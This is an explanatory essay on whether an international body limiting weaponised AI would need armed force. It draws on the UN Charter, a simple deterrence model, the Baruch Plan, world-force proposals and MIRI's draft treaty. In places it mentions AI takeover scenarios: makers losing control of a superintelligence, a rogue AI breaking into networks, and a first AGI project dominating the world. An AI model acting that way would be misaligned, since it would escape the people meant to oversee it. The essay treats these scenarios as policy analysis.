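# Military Power in an International Body That Limits Weaponised AI and Global War

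## What international bodies can do by force today

An international body that limits weaponised AI would be a treaty organisation whose member states accept common limits on military uses of artificial intelligence and check one another's compliance. No such body exists. Weaponised AI means AI used to attack, for example in weapons that choose their own targets, automated cyberattacks or the design of pathogens. Supporters of such a body disagree about whether it would need armed force, mostly because some states would not join.

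A non-member state, meaning one that never joined the treaty or has since left it, might fill a data centre with chips and begin to train a system that the members have forbidden, without yet having harmed anyone. Or, a year later, its software agents might break into a member's power grid and shut it down. In either case, the members have to decide how to respond and who may give the order. They could protest, cut off trade, sabotage the machines, bomb the building or do nothing. No organisation of this kind has faced either case, so most of the evidence comes from the United Nations, nuclear and chemical arms control, and past strikes on weapons programmes. These are analogies, and a data centre differs from a uranium plant in ways that sometimes matter a great deal.

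### What a body might limit

"Limiting military AI" can mean limiting AI weapons, the use of AI in nuclear command, or the development of superintelligence, and force would play a different role in each.

AI weapons are mostly software plus fairly cheap hardware, and many states can make them. Outsiders often learn of a breach only when somebody uses the weapon. A body that limits these weapons would therefore put much of its effort into responding to attacks, a familiar job for armed forces.

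Nuclear command covers the systems that warn leaders of an attack, advise them and carry their launch orders. The usual proposal is that a human must always decide whether to launch. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and none of them is likely to let foreign inspectors read its command software. An army probably couldn't enforce the rule either, since attacking a nuclear state's command system could well start the war the rule is meant to prevent. Such a limit has to depend on each state's own interest in keeping it.

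Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of thinking. A limit on ASI would ban building it at all. People who fear ASI think its makers could lose control of it or use it to dominate everyone else, and that by then it would be too late to respond. So enforcement would have to come before any harm. Large training runs need buildings, chips and electricity, which a strike could target. Force probably has its strongest practical justification here but its weakest legal one, because a training run is not an attack.

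### The UN Charter, step by step

Any new body would start from the law in the UN Charter of 1945. The Charter's drafters wanted collective security, in which all members promise to act together against any aggressor. Article 2(4) bars members from using or threatening force against another state's territory or independence. The ban on threats matters for a body that hopes to deter, because a standing promise to bomb forbidden data centres is itself a threat of force and needs its own legal basis.

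The Charter's ban on force has two main exceptions, one of which is force authorised by the Security Council, the UN's fifteen-member body for peace and security. If members of the AI treaty brought the case of the forbidden data centre to the Council, it would first have to find, under Article 39, a "threat to the peace", a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and the Council has read the phrase broadly. Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, treated any spread of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons as such a threat, even if no one had used them. The Council could treat the training of ASI in the same way, but that would stretch the precedent, because experts disagree about what ASI would do but not about what nerve agents do.

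After that finding, the Council can order sanctions under Article 41. It can tell all UN members to cut trade, transport, communications and diplomatic ties with the state, as it did in part against North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test. Sanctions against an AI project would most obviously cut off chips and rented computing power. If the Council judges that sanctions have failed or would fail, it can take military action by air, sea or land under Article 42.

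Under Article 43 of the UN Charter, members were to sign agreements pledging forces that the Security Council could call on. No state has ever signed one, because the great powers could not agree on the size and make-up of the force. The Council can therefore decide to use military force, but it has no army of its own to carry out the decision.

Self-defence is the other exception. Under Article 51, a state that suffers an armed attack may fight back, alone or with allies, until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace, and it must report what it does to the Council at once. This fits the attack on the power grid fairly well, provided the damage is grave enough to count as an armed attack. The data centre is a harder case, because members who wanted to bomb a training run would have to argue that self-defence covers dangers that have not yet produced an attack, which states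 and lawyers have disputed for decades.

The Security Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten others that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. A decision to impose sanctions or use force needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it. An abstention does not block the decision. A permanent member must abstain from some votes on the peaceful settlement of its own disputes, but not from votes on sanctions or military action, so it can veto measures against itself. It can also veto measures against a friendly state. An amendment to abolish the veto would need ratification by all five permanent members.

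The veto limits the Security Council more on AI than on most weapons, because the United States and China lead in building the most capable systems and each can block action against itself. The Council could in principle still act against a small state that hosts a forbidden project.

### Whose force it would be

Proposals for "enforcement" often do not distinguish between three arrangements that work quite differently: a force that the body commands, a force that it authorises, and force that states use on their own.

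UN peacekeepers are the closest existing example of a force commanded by an international body's own officers. But governments lend the soldiers for each mission and can withdraw them, and the soldiers normally deploy with the consent of the host state, which a state building forbidden AI would be unlikely to give.

An international body that authorises force relies on governments to carry it out. In 1990 the Security Council allowed states cooperating with Kuwait to use "all necessary means" to drive out the Iraqi army, and a coalition under American command did so. The Council did not run the campaign and could not have made any government join it. The International Atomic Energy Agency and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which police nuclear and chemical treaties, have inspectors but no soldiers. The most either can do when a state cheats is report it to the UN,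 where a permanent member of the Security Council can veto the use of force. An AI agency set up the same way would also have no soldiers and would face the same veto.

States use force on their own when they claim self-defence, or act with little legal justification. They can move quickly and need nobody's vote. They also choose targets by their own judgement and for their own reasons, a practice that a common body is supposed to replace.

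From here on, "hard military capacity" means armed force that a body can order into action, whether the force is its own or members have pledged it in advance. Authorising force is not enough. By this definition, the UN has very little hard military capacity, and the arms control agencies have none.

### When a threat deters

Most advocates of force hope never to use it. They want deterrence, which means preventing an act by convincing the actor that it will not pay. The simplest model of this needs one inequality. Let stopping the project be worth 0 to the state. Success is worth B. If others detect the project and stop it by a strike, the state loses C, and the chance of this is d. Going ahead is then worth (1 − d)B − dC on average, and the threat deters the state only if that sum is below zero:

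dC > (1 − d)B, or equally d > B/(B + C).

Suppose a state values a somewhat better autonomous drone at 10 (B) and the loss from a strike at 40 (C). The threshold is 10/50, so the threat deters the state if the chance of detection and a successful strike is above 20 per cent. If the prize is instead lasting dominance over every rival, B might be 360. With C still at 40, the threshold rises to 360/400, or 90 per cent, and the same threat no longer deters a state that thinks it has a better than one in ten chance of getting away with it.

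For d, others have to notice the project, then decide to act, then hit it hard enough. The number is the product of the chances of these three steps, each given that the step before it succeeded. If the chances are 80, 50 and 75 per cent, d is only 30 per cent, which deters the drone-builder but not the seeker of dominance. To deter the latter at those odds, C would have to exceed 840, which is 21 times the loss from the original strike and probably means war on the country itself. A veto can lower the chance of a decision to act. If the state has a protector on the Council and no one will act without a Council vote, that chance might fall from 50 per cent to 10 per cent. Then d drops to 6 per cent and deters neither. All these figures are invented to show how the chances multiply.

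Strategists distinguish deterrence by punishment, which threatens the actor with harm after the act, from deterrence by denial, which convinces the actor that the act will fail. In this model, a harsher strike raises C, while better detection and more reliable strikes raise d. When the prize is enormous, raising d seems more worthwhile than raising C.

The assumption that stopping is worth 0 may be the weakest part of the model. A government that expects a rival to get there first sees stopping as a loss. If that loss is L, the threshold rises to (B + L)/(B + C). With B at 10, C at 40 and L at 20, it rises from 20 to 60 per cent. Agreements can help here, because L shrinks when a state can see that its rivals have stopped, and a weaker threat is then enough to deter it. The model also leaves out mistakes. A state's leaders act on what they believe about d, B and C, and those beliefs may be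 quite wrong.

### AI agreements in December 2026

Governments and companies have made many promises about AI, but none is backed by armed force and few carry any penalty.

President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. No other government is a party, so it is not a treaty. Trump published the two-page text on his social network, Truth Social. Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) that the companies committed to internal controls on their most advanced models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee these measures. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should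 police themselves. The Chinese newspaper 新京报, citing American media, reported in *加强对前沿人工智能模型的安全管控 美国多家科技企业签署协议* (2026) that the text lists no government enforcement or penalties.

The accord's title also misleads about its subject. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, explains that "super intelligence" in the title is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. On the day of the signing, he also issued a separate executive order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). So the accord does not forbid ASI. It does not deal with weapons either. *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, a column by Mahmood (2026), complains that it covers neither autonomous drones nor AI agents that can start cyberattacks.

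The nearest thing to an arrangement between states is the one the United States and China announced a few days earlier. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments as saying that they set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Such a channel could be quite valuable after the attack on the power grid, when the victim wants to know whether the other government ordered it, but it would not stop a government from ordering such an attack.

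Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. In a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he referred both to "any military decisions" and to a ban on autonomy "for major military actions". Those are different rules, and "involved" could mean anything from making the decision to watching a screen. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi urged that AI always remain under human control, but it mentions no agreement on military decisions. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep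 humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Xi and President Joe Biden made a clearer statement on nuclear command in November 2024, affirming that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it also had no inspections to back it up.

If anything, wider groups of states have moved away from binding limits. The first AI summit, held in Britain in 2023, produced the Bletchley Declaration, which had 28 signatories and heavily emphasised safety. MeriTalk reported that the later New Delhi Declaration stresses "industry-led voluntary measures". Europe does have binding rules. The European Union can fine companies under its AI Act, and the Council of Europe, a separate organisation of European states, opened a treaty on AI and human rights for signature in 2024. But the Act exempts systems built only for military use, and the treaty does not cover national defence.

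Mahmood doubts that the United States and China will go further soon. On his reading of history, two states have never agreed to regulate a critical technology in a way that ended the stronger state's lead or held back the weaker state's development. Some in Washington also want to widen the American lead before they negotiate. But his rule covers only deals between two states, and most of the world joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 even though it is openly unequal. Unlike China, though, most of the states that accepted the treaty's worse terms were not racing for the lead.

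The Security Council itself may change. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi, Trump and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, whose countries hold three of the five vetoes, committed to UN reform and to a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their declaration, published in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), does not mention AI or the veto. In a passage aimed at the International Criminal Court, it calls state consent "of paramount importance", an awkward principle for anyone who hopes to bind states that refuse to join. Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

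## The case for a force under the body's own command

Advocates of an international army have complained for a century about declarations that, like the one from Shenzhen, force no country to comply. They point out that a town's laws bind even its strongest resident because the police are stronger, and that the police rarely have to fight because everyone knows this. States have no such force above them. A small state that breaks a treaty may face a coalition, while a great power can often break one and dare the others to respond. The advocates conclude that a limit on weaponised AI would bind the powerful only if the body enforcing it could defeat any violator.

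A standing force would also save time. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and the coalition's air campaign began on 17 January 1991. In the five and a half months between, the United States moved troops, won the Security Council's approval and bargained with dozens of governments, each of which had reason to let the others pay. A large AI training run usually lasts a few months. If a non-member state began one when the members started recruiting a coalition, it could well finish the run before the coalition attacked. A standing force would remove the need to recruit troops, but the members would still have to agree on whether to act, which can take just as long.

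In the deterrence model, such a force raises d, the chance that others detect and stop the project. If governments trust the body to stop their rivals, the force may also lower L, the loss from holding back while a rival carries on. Campaigners for a standing UN force against genocide make much the same argument about speed.

### From the League of Nations to the Baruch Plan

During the talks that founded the League of Nations in 1919, the French delegate Léon Bourgeois asked for an international army, or at least a permanent general staff to plan joint operations. France had just survived a German invasion and wanted a guarantee against another. President Woodrow Wilson objected that this would replace national militarism with an international kind, and the British also opposed the idea. The League's Council could recommend how many troops each member should send against an aggressor, but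 members could ignore the recommendation.

In *The Problem of the Twentieth Century* (1930), the Welsh politician David Davies proposed a way for a small international force to defeat a much larger national army. National armies would keep only the kinds of weapons they had before the First World War, and only an international police force would have newer ones such as tanks, bombers and poison gas. But every state would have to hand over all its modern weapons, and any country with an aircraft industry could build bombers again. The problem is worse with AI, because the chips that run a hospital's software can also run a cyberattack.

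The atomic bomb made the idea more urgent. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the UN's Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority. His speech, reproduced in full in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), drew on a report that Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had given President Truman in March. The Authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, and governments could do only harmless work, under licence. As the Carnegie Endowment (2005) explains, Baruch thought this would make compliance fairly simple to check, because a government would break the rules merely by possessing an enrichment plant.

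Baruch went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal on punishment. He wanted "condign punishments", meaning deserved ones, for a list of international crimes that included possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants and running a dangerous project without a licence. He wanted the penalties to be as immediate and certain as possible, and no permanent member of the Security Council to be able to use its veto to protect a violator. He told the delegates that punishment had to be fast because "the bomb does not wait upon debate", and estimated that a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

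Baruch did not say who would carry out the punishments, and his plan included no army. In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and he offered to give them up only after the controls were working. Until then, punishment without a veto would in practice have meant American punishment, as Moscow could see. Delegates who had applauded the speech privately called the veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. Within days the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with atomic weapons banned and the existing ones destroyed first. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported the proposal to Washington.

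The Commission endorsed the American approach that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan then failed in the Security Council. Softer terms might not have saved it. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Even if they had accepted the ban on vetoes, somebody would still have needed the strength to punish the Soviet Union for any violation.

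### What each power wanted in 1947

Meanwhile, officers from the five permanent members were trying to design a force. In February 1946 the Security Council had told its Military Staff Committee, made up of the five chiefs of staff or their representatives, to work out how UN members should supply the troops they had promised under Article 43 of the Charter. The Committee's April 1947 report contained 41 draft articles, 25 of which the Committee had agreed on.

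Even the agreed parts of the text in the United Nations' *Article 43* would have given the Council little control over the force. It would have consisted of national units under commanders who were appointed by their own governments and could talk directly to them "on all matters". The Committee would have set strategy once the Council called the units into service, but at all other times they would have remained under purely national command. The force would have counted as hard military capacity, but it would have been far from an army that belonged to the UN.

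The powers disagreed most obviously about size. On 30 June 1947 the Committee gave the Council provisional estimates, which appear in The Harvard Crimson's *U.N. 'Police' Force*. The Soviet officers declined to give numbers until the Council had settled the principles. *The Origins of the Soviet-American Conflict Over United Nations Peacekeeping* (Geib, 1974) gives the figures the Soviet Union later said it had in mind.

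| | Ground troops | Aircraft | Larger warships |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 20 divisions (about 280,000 men) | 3,800 | 3 battleships, 6 carriers, 15 cruisers |
| France | 16 divisions | 1,275 | 3 battleships, 6 carriers, 9 cruisers |
| Britain, with China agreeing | 8 to 12 divisions | 1,200 | 2 battleships, 4 carriers, 6 cruisers |
| Soviet Union | about 125,000 men | 900 | 5 or 6 cruisers |

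The talks broke down over what each power would contribute. The United States, Britain, France and China wanted "comparable" contributions, so that one power might send mostly ships and another mostly infantry. The Soviet Union wanted equal contributions, with the same number of land, sea and air units from each power. The Soviet rule would have limited every power's naval contribution to what the weakest navy could match, and the whole force would have been small. Gromyko argued that comparable contributions would give some powers an advantage and that they might use UN troops for their own ends.

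Other disputes came from the same suspicion. The Soviet Union wanted each contingent to stay inside its own country until called, and to go home within 30 to 90 days of finishing a task. The Western powers wanted to keep troops wherever they had legal access and to withdraw them "as soon as possible". Gromyko thought that phrase could become an excuse never to leave.

The proposed American contribution was also modest. Ridgway's secret memorandum, *Proposed U.S. Contribution to the United Nations Security Forces* (1947), recommended an army contingent of two divisions, or 50,000 to 60,000 men including support troops, which was a tenth of the divisions his delegation had suggested for the whole force. General Ridgway, who represented the US Army on the Committee, wanted the contingent kept small because the United States would have to "write it off" once the Council had sent it somewhere.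 He also feared that a Russian general might command a smaller unit and waste American lives, in which case public opinion could force a withdrawal and the operation would collapse. Britain had made a much larger offer on paper. According to the U.S. State Department's *British Proposal To Make the Whole of a Nation's Forces Available* (1946), it suggested that each member pledge all its forces to the Council, so far as "other commitments" allowed. This condition would have let any government withhold forces by citing other commitments.

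The Council stopped discussing the report on 15 July 1947 and never returned to it. The Cold War had begun by then, so this one failure may be weak evidence about other times. Even so, it counts against proposals for a stronger force, because the five permanent members could not agree even on one that posed almost no danger to any of them. Each could have vetoed any use of the troops against itself, and the largest version of the force would have had some 300,000 men, against Soviet armed forces that Khrushchev later put at 2.9 million.

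### Disarming until the police are strongest

A body can become stronger than its members either by building up its own forces or by having its members give up theirs. Grenville Clark, an American lawyer, and Louis Sohn, a law professor at Harvard, chose the second approach in *World Peace Through World Law* (1958). They proposed to rewrite the UN Charter so that all countries abolished their armed forces over roughly a decade and kept only lightly armed police. A world peace force would grow as national armies shrank. It would have 200,000 to 600,000 full-time members and a reserve of 600,000 to 1.2 million.

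Clark and Sohn took the danger of a military takeover seriously. Their proposed force would recruit individuals instead of using national units, so no government could withdraw its contingent. Citizens of any one country could make up at most 3 per cent of the force, and officers from smaller nations would oversee it. It would not normally hold nuclear weapons but could get them from a separate UN agency in an extreme case, such as an attack by a state that had hidden nuclear weapons.

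American governments came close to endorsing the same idea. In February 1960 the secretary of state, Christian Herter, called for an international armed force and for cuts in national forces until no nation or group of nations could effectively oppose the international one. The U.S. State Department's *Freedom From War* (1961), which the Kennedy administration presented to the General Assembly, set out three stages of disarmament. By the third, "no state would have the military power to challenge" a UN Peace Force that had grown stronger at each stage. That September, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a joint statement of principles that included an international peace force. They did not agree on how to check the weapons that states kept, and no treaty followed.

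The Soviet writer Koravin had already identified the problem in a February 1961 article that Geib quotes. Koravin considered what would happen if the world created an international army before it disarmed. If that army were stronger than the Soviet and American armies, he argued, the result would be an unprecedented "supermilitarism". If it were weaker, it could act only against small countries, which would make the inequality between states permanent. Koravin had an obvious interest in this conclusion because his government opposed such a force, but his argument is still a good one.

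Disarming first does not fully solve this problem. In a world without armies, 600,000 soldiers could defeat any state, so every state would have to trust them completely. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1962 that countries would keep the knowledge and factories to rearm, so a disarmed world could see a race to rebuild weapons. The peace force would have to win that race each time. The AI equivalent of this race is breakout, a rush to finish a forbidden system before others can stop it.

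### Versions for AI and other dangerous technologies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more general case for strong enforcement in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are harmless or mixed, but one might be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nuclear weapons turned out to need rare materials and large industrial plants. He argued that cities might not have survived if anyone could have made these weapons in a kitchen.

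He hypothesises that continued invention will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless humanity leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing things nearly everyone opposes, the world cannot reliably solve its global coordination problems, and people's motives vary enough that somebody will use whatever destructive technology exists. The remedies he examined were extremely thorough policing within states and strong governance above them. Policing matters most against a hostile group with an AI-designed pathogen, while global governance matters most against a state that expects to win by striking first.

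The argument works only if some possible technology would by default destroy the civilisation that invents it (Bostrom's "black ball") and weaker measures would not contain it. Bostrom did not claim to know either, and he warned that the powers needed for safety could also serve a tyrant. Even if every step is right, the argument supports reliable enforcement somewhere, which does not necessarily require an army under an international commander.

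Proposals specific to AI tend to base the body's strength on control of computing instead of troops. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, describe a single, highly secure institution that alone could develop advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most kinds of human intellectual work. Member states would make cloud companies block all other training runs above a suggested limit of 10²⁴ calculations. They would also deny advanced chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment to states outside the treaty. *Taking control* (2023), which Miotti wrote with Akash Wasil, pairs the consortium with a global cap on computing power so that its researchers need not race anyone.

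MAGIC closely resembles Baruch's Authority but has no equivalent of his punishments. Hausenloy and colleagues expressly leave aside the rules needed to enforce the ban. Export controls would do little against a state that already had enough chips or could make its own. Hausenloy and colleagues expect that the size limit would have to fall as better methods got more ability from the same amount of computation, so members would have more and more sites to watch. Baruch's simple test for cheating would also be hard to apply, because a large data centre can do much legal work, whereas an enrichment plant outside the Authority would have been a breach in itself.

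Yoshua Bengio, one of the computer scientists who developed modern AI, planned for the case where prevention fails. His essay *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (*Journal of Democracy*, 2023) proposes a network of non-profit laboratories in allied countries that would develop safe AI able to defend against rogue systems. His *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* adds that such laboratories, controlled by several governments and located in different countries, could spread power more widely. He fears that whoever controls a superintelligence could dominate everyone else if no "counter-acting power" exists.

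The laboratories would provide deterrence by denial. If their defences allowed hospitals and power grids to withstand an AI attack, a state would gain less by launching one, and no bombing would be needed to deter it. But the laboratories could not stop a state from training a forbidden system, and their defences would help only if they kept pace with that system. Research into how a rogue AI might break into a network also teaches people how to do it, so governments would have to watch the laboratories too.

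Under the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal, an international organisation would hold most of the world's advanced computing power in a few closely monitored places. It would cut minor violators off from the best AI models, serious ones from all advanced models, and the worst from ordinary computing power as well. A minority of members, perhaps 30 per cent, could also shut down the machines remotely, so even a large majority could not shield a dangerous project. As a last resort, individual states could fire missiles at the data centres, which the organisation would build far from cities.

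Losing access to the organisation's machines could badly hurt a member whose economy depended on them, but it would have little effect on a non-member state that ran its own chips on its own soil. Remote shutdown would work only if a manufacturer had built it into those chips beforehand. Otherwise, the strategy would depend on missiles that belong to national governments. Computing power can therefore replace troops only against states that have already joined.

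### Could such a force deter without dominating?

Controlling computing power may not avoid Koravin's dilemma. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if AI then improved fast enough. MAGIC is designed to be that project. Baruch wanted his Authority to lead the world in atomic knowledge partly because such a lead is a source of power, and a lead in superintelligence would probably be a far greater source. The consortium might therefore be able to coerce every state even without soldiers.

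A body could perhaps deter a nuclear power without being stronger than it. France and Britain have far fewer warheads than Russia and still expect to deter a Russian attack. An international force with a few nuclear submarines might protect itself in the same way. But it could hardly stop a training run by threatening to destroy a city, since few people would believe the threat. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found in *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017) that states with nuclear weapons have been no better than others at using threats to win concessions. This limit on what it could threaten also makes such a force somewhat less frightening to everyone else.

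To stop a data centre in the United States, China or Russia, the body would need conventional weapons that could get through that country's air defences and a way to deter a nuclear response. With both, it would be a major military power. Supporters of such a force usually propose to make it safe through its recruitment, command or weapons.

National quotas bring the most benefit with the fewest drawbacks. Clark and Sohn's rule would limit each country's citizens to 3 per cent of the force. Citizens of today's nine nuclear states could then make up at most 27 per cent of it, and no single government could easily turn it into its own army. The rule offers less protection against the force's own leaders, or against a majority of members who want to use the force on a minority. It would also limit the body's AI expertise, because many of the people who understand the most advanced systems are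 American or Chinese, and the body could hire rather few of them.

Split command protects better against misuse, but it weakens deterrence. Suppose three separate councils must approve a strike, and each has a 95 per cent chance of saying yes when it should. All three agree only 86 per cent of the time. The dominance-seeker in the earlier example goes ahead unless it faces at least a 90 per cent chance of being stopped, so it would go ahead here even if inspectors caught every project and every strike succeeded. The figures are invented, but any extra approval that can fail lowers the odds of a strike when one is warranted. By contrast, the 30 per cent rule for shutting down machines makes action likely, but it lets a minority switch off a project that most members consider harmless.

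A force with limited arms might have long-range conventional missiles, cyber units and special forces, but no nuclear weapons and no army large enough to occupy a country. It could wreck a data centre in a state with weak air defences and no nuclear protector, but it could not then conquer that state. Most governments could probably accept such a force. If a nuclear state threatened to retaliate, the members hosting the force's bases would have to decide whether a strike was worth the risk to their own cities.

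A force under all three safeguards could still deter small and medium-sized states, which would be useful if a forbidden project moved abroad to escape the rules. It would not deter the United States or China, where companies build the most capable systems. To deter them with its own force, the body would have to be strong enough to alarm every other state as well, unless the two countries first disarmed to a degree that neither has ever come close to accepting.

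## The case for member states using force under treaty rules

The United States and China already have the missiles, aircraft and cyber units that an international force would need. Some campaigners against superintelligence would therefore leave the weapons with national governments, which would agree by treaty when to use them. A central body would count chips, send inspectors and judge disputes, but it would command no troops, so no state would have to fear a new army stronger than its own.

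The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has worked out this position in the most detail. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence made with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth, whoever made it. If they are right, a country gains no safety by banning such work at home while a data centre in Iceland carries on. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) argues that shutting down 5 per cent of AI research would not save 5 per cent of lives, but would only delay everyone's death a little. He concludes that a ban has to hold everywhere, including in states that never agreed to it.

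Yudkowsky had already argued for military enforcement in a 2023 article for *Time*, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, which called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of AI chips, he wrote, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and should fear a war less than a breach of the halt. He also wrote that nuclear-armed allies should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely. In 2026 he stood by the airstrike wording, but added that a conventional missile would be enough and that nobody should break the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. He argues that force should back the ban as it backs a tax law, predictably enough that everyone can avoid having it used against them.

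In the deterrence model, a leader who shares Yudkowsky's view does not need to be deterred, because success (B) then has a negative value. Other leaders might see a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page of the book's online companion, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that such a leader might go ahead. But they expect the leader to back down if the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom all made clear that they saw the project as a threat to their lives. Force under the treaty therefore matters most when the great powers are frightened and some other state is not, since the great powers would never sign without that fear and force would add little if every state shared it.

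### What Article XII allows

Four of the institute's researchers have drafted such a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, the same limit that Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis suggested for their consortium. Members would have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. A Coalition Technical Body would track the chips and check how members use them. It would answer to an Executive Council, which would begin with two members, the United States and China, and decide by consensus.

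*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the book's online companion, instead gives the council 15 seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and lets a simple majority approve an inspection. The two-member council is less representative and gives each member a veto, but it is probably more likely to attract the two countries that matter most.

Article XII governs "Protective Actions", meaning sabotage, seizure or military action against forbidden AI development. It begins with the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and adds that the scale and speed of the danger may require states to act before any attack.

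Any member may then act without a vote of the Executive Council, which can recommend a Protective Action but cannot order one. No member has to act, however. Article I obliges members only to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" against development outside the treaty, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) confirms that they need not themselves enforce the ban against outsiders. The body would therefore have no hard military capacity of its own, although its strongest members would have a great deal.

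The acting state must have "credible evidence" that a state or other actor, inside or outside the treaty, is working towards superintelligence or is about to start. Scher and colleagues do not define "credible", but they make intent easier to establish. Under Article II, members assume that any unauthorised training over the limits aims at superintelligence. The limit is low enough that a company training a fairly ordinary chatbot could count in law as trying to build a superintelligence. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about three times as much computation as the limit allows. The assumption does not cover merely owning an unregistered cluster, so a state that wanted to strike before training began would still have to argue that the owner was aiming for superintelligence.

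Force is supposed to be a last resort. Members should normally try other measures first, such as trade restrictions, sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. They may skip all of these in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations".

The article's examples of permitted means are cyber sabotage, seizing chips, military action to disable or destroy AI hardware, and disabling particular facilities. The list is not exhaustive, and the article does not rule out nuclear weapons, although Yudkowsky does. Members must limit harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which is a loose standard.

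The article is stricter about aims. A member may act only to stop superintelligence and may not use the danger as a pretext for taking territory or resources, changing a government or pursuing wider military goals. It may not occupy land permanently, but temporary occupation seems to be allowed, which could matter if the chips were in a bunker that bombs could not reach.

The acting state must publish a statement at the start of the action, or as soon as security permits. The statement must explain the action's purpose, name the activities and assets it targets, set out the conditions for stopping, and promise to stop once those conditions are met. It does not have to include the evidence.

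The action must end as soon as the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has stopped, the target verifiably gives up or destroys the chips, or the acting state decides that the threat has passed.

Members also promise not to treat a "measured" Protective Action as aggression, and not to answer it with reprisals or sanctions, even if it hits their own data centre. This may be the most useful clause in the article, because it could stop a strike from leading to a wider conflict. If the United States bombed a site in a country friendly to China, China would already have agreed not to retaliate, provided it accepted that the strike was measured. The promise would not bind non-member states.

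The Executive Council reviews every Protective Action. If it finds one unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, the Council can demand closer monitoring of the offender, make the offender give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend a Protective Action against the offender. But the Council decides by consensus, and no rule makes a member abstain when its own conduct is under review, so the United States or China could presumably block any finding against itself.

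### States that refuse to join, or leave

A non-member state could damage the agreement long before it built anything dangerous. In an essay, MIRI describes how members might move secret research there, a few leading researchers could emigrate with their rare skills, and its companies could undercut firms that pay compliance costs. Its scientists might also find ways to train powerful systems on fewer chips, which would make every hidden cluster more dangerous. The worst case is a breakout that members notice but doubt they can stop. They might then abandon the treaty and join the race. In the model, one outsider can raise L, the loss from holding back, for everyone else.

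The institute would start with persuasion. Members would get access to the coalition's supervised computing power, and poorer members would also get technical help. Non-members would lose access to new AI chips and could not sell AI services to members. Members would use force only against a state that still went ahead.

A treaty normally binds only the states that join it, so the drafters cannot accuse a non-member of breaking this one. They rely on self-defence instead, arguing that if a superintelligence built anywhere would kill people everywhere, a state may protect itself from the project whether or not the builder has signed the treaty. This argument depends on a disputed reading of Article 51 of the UN Charter that allows force before any attack.

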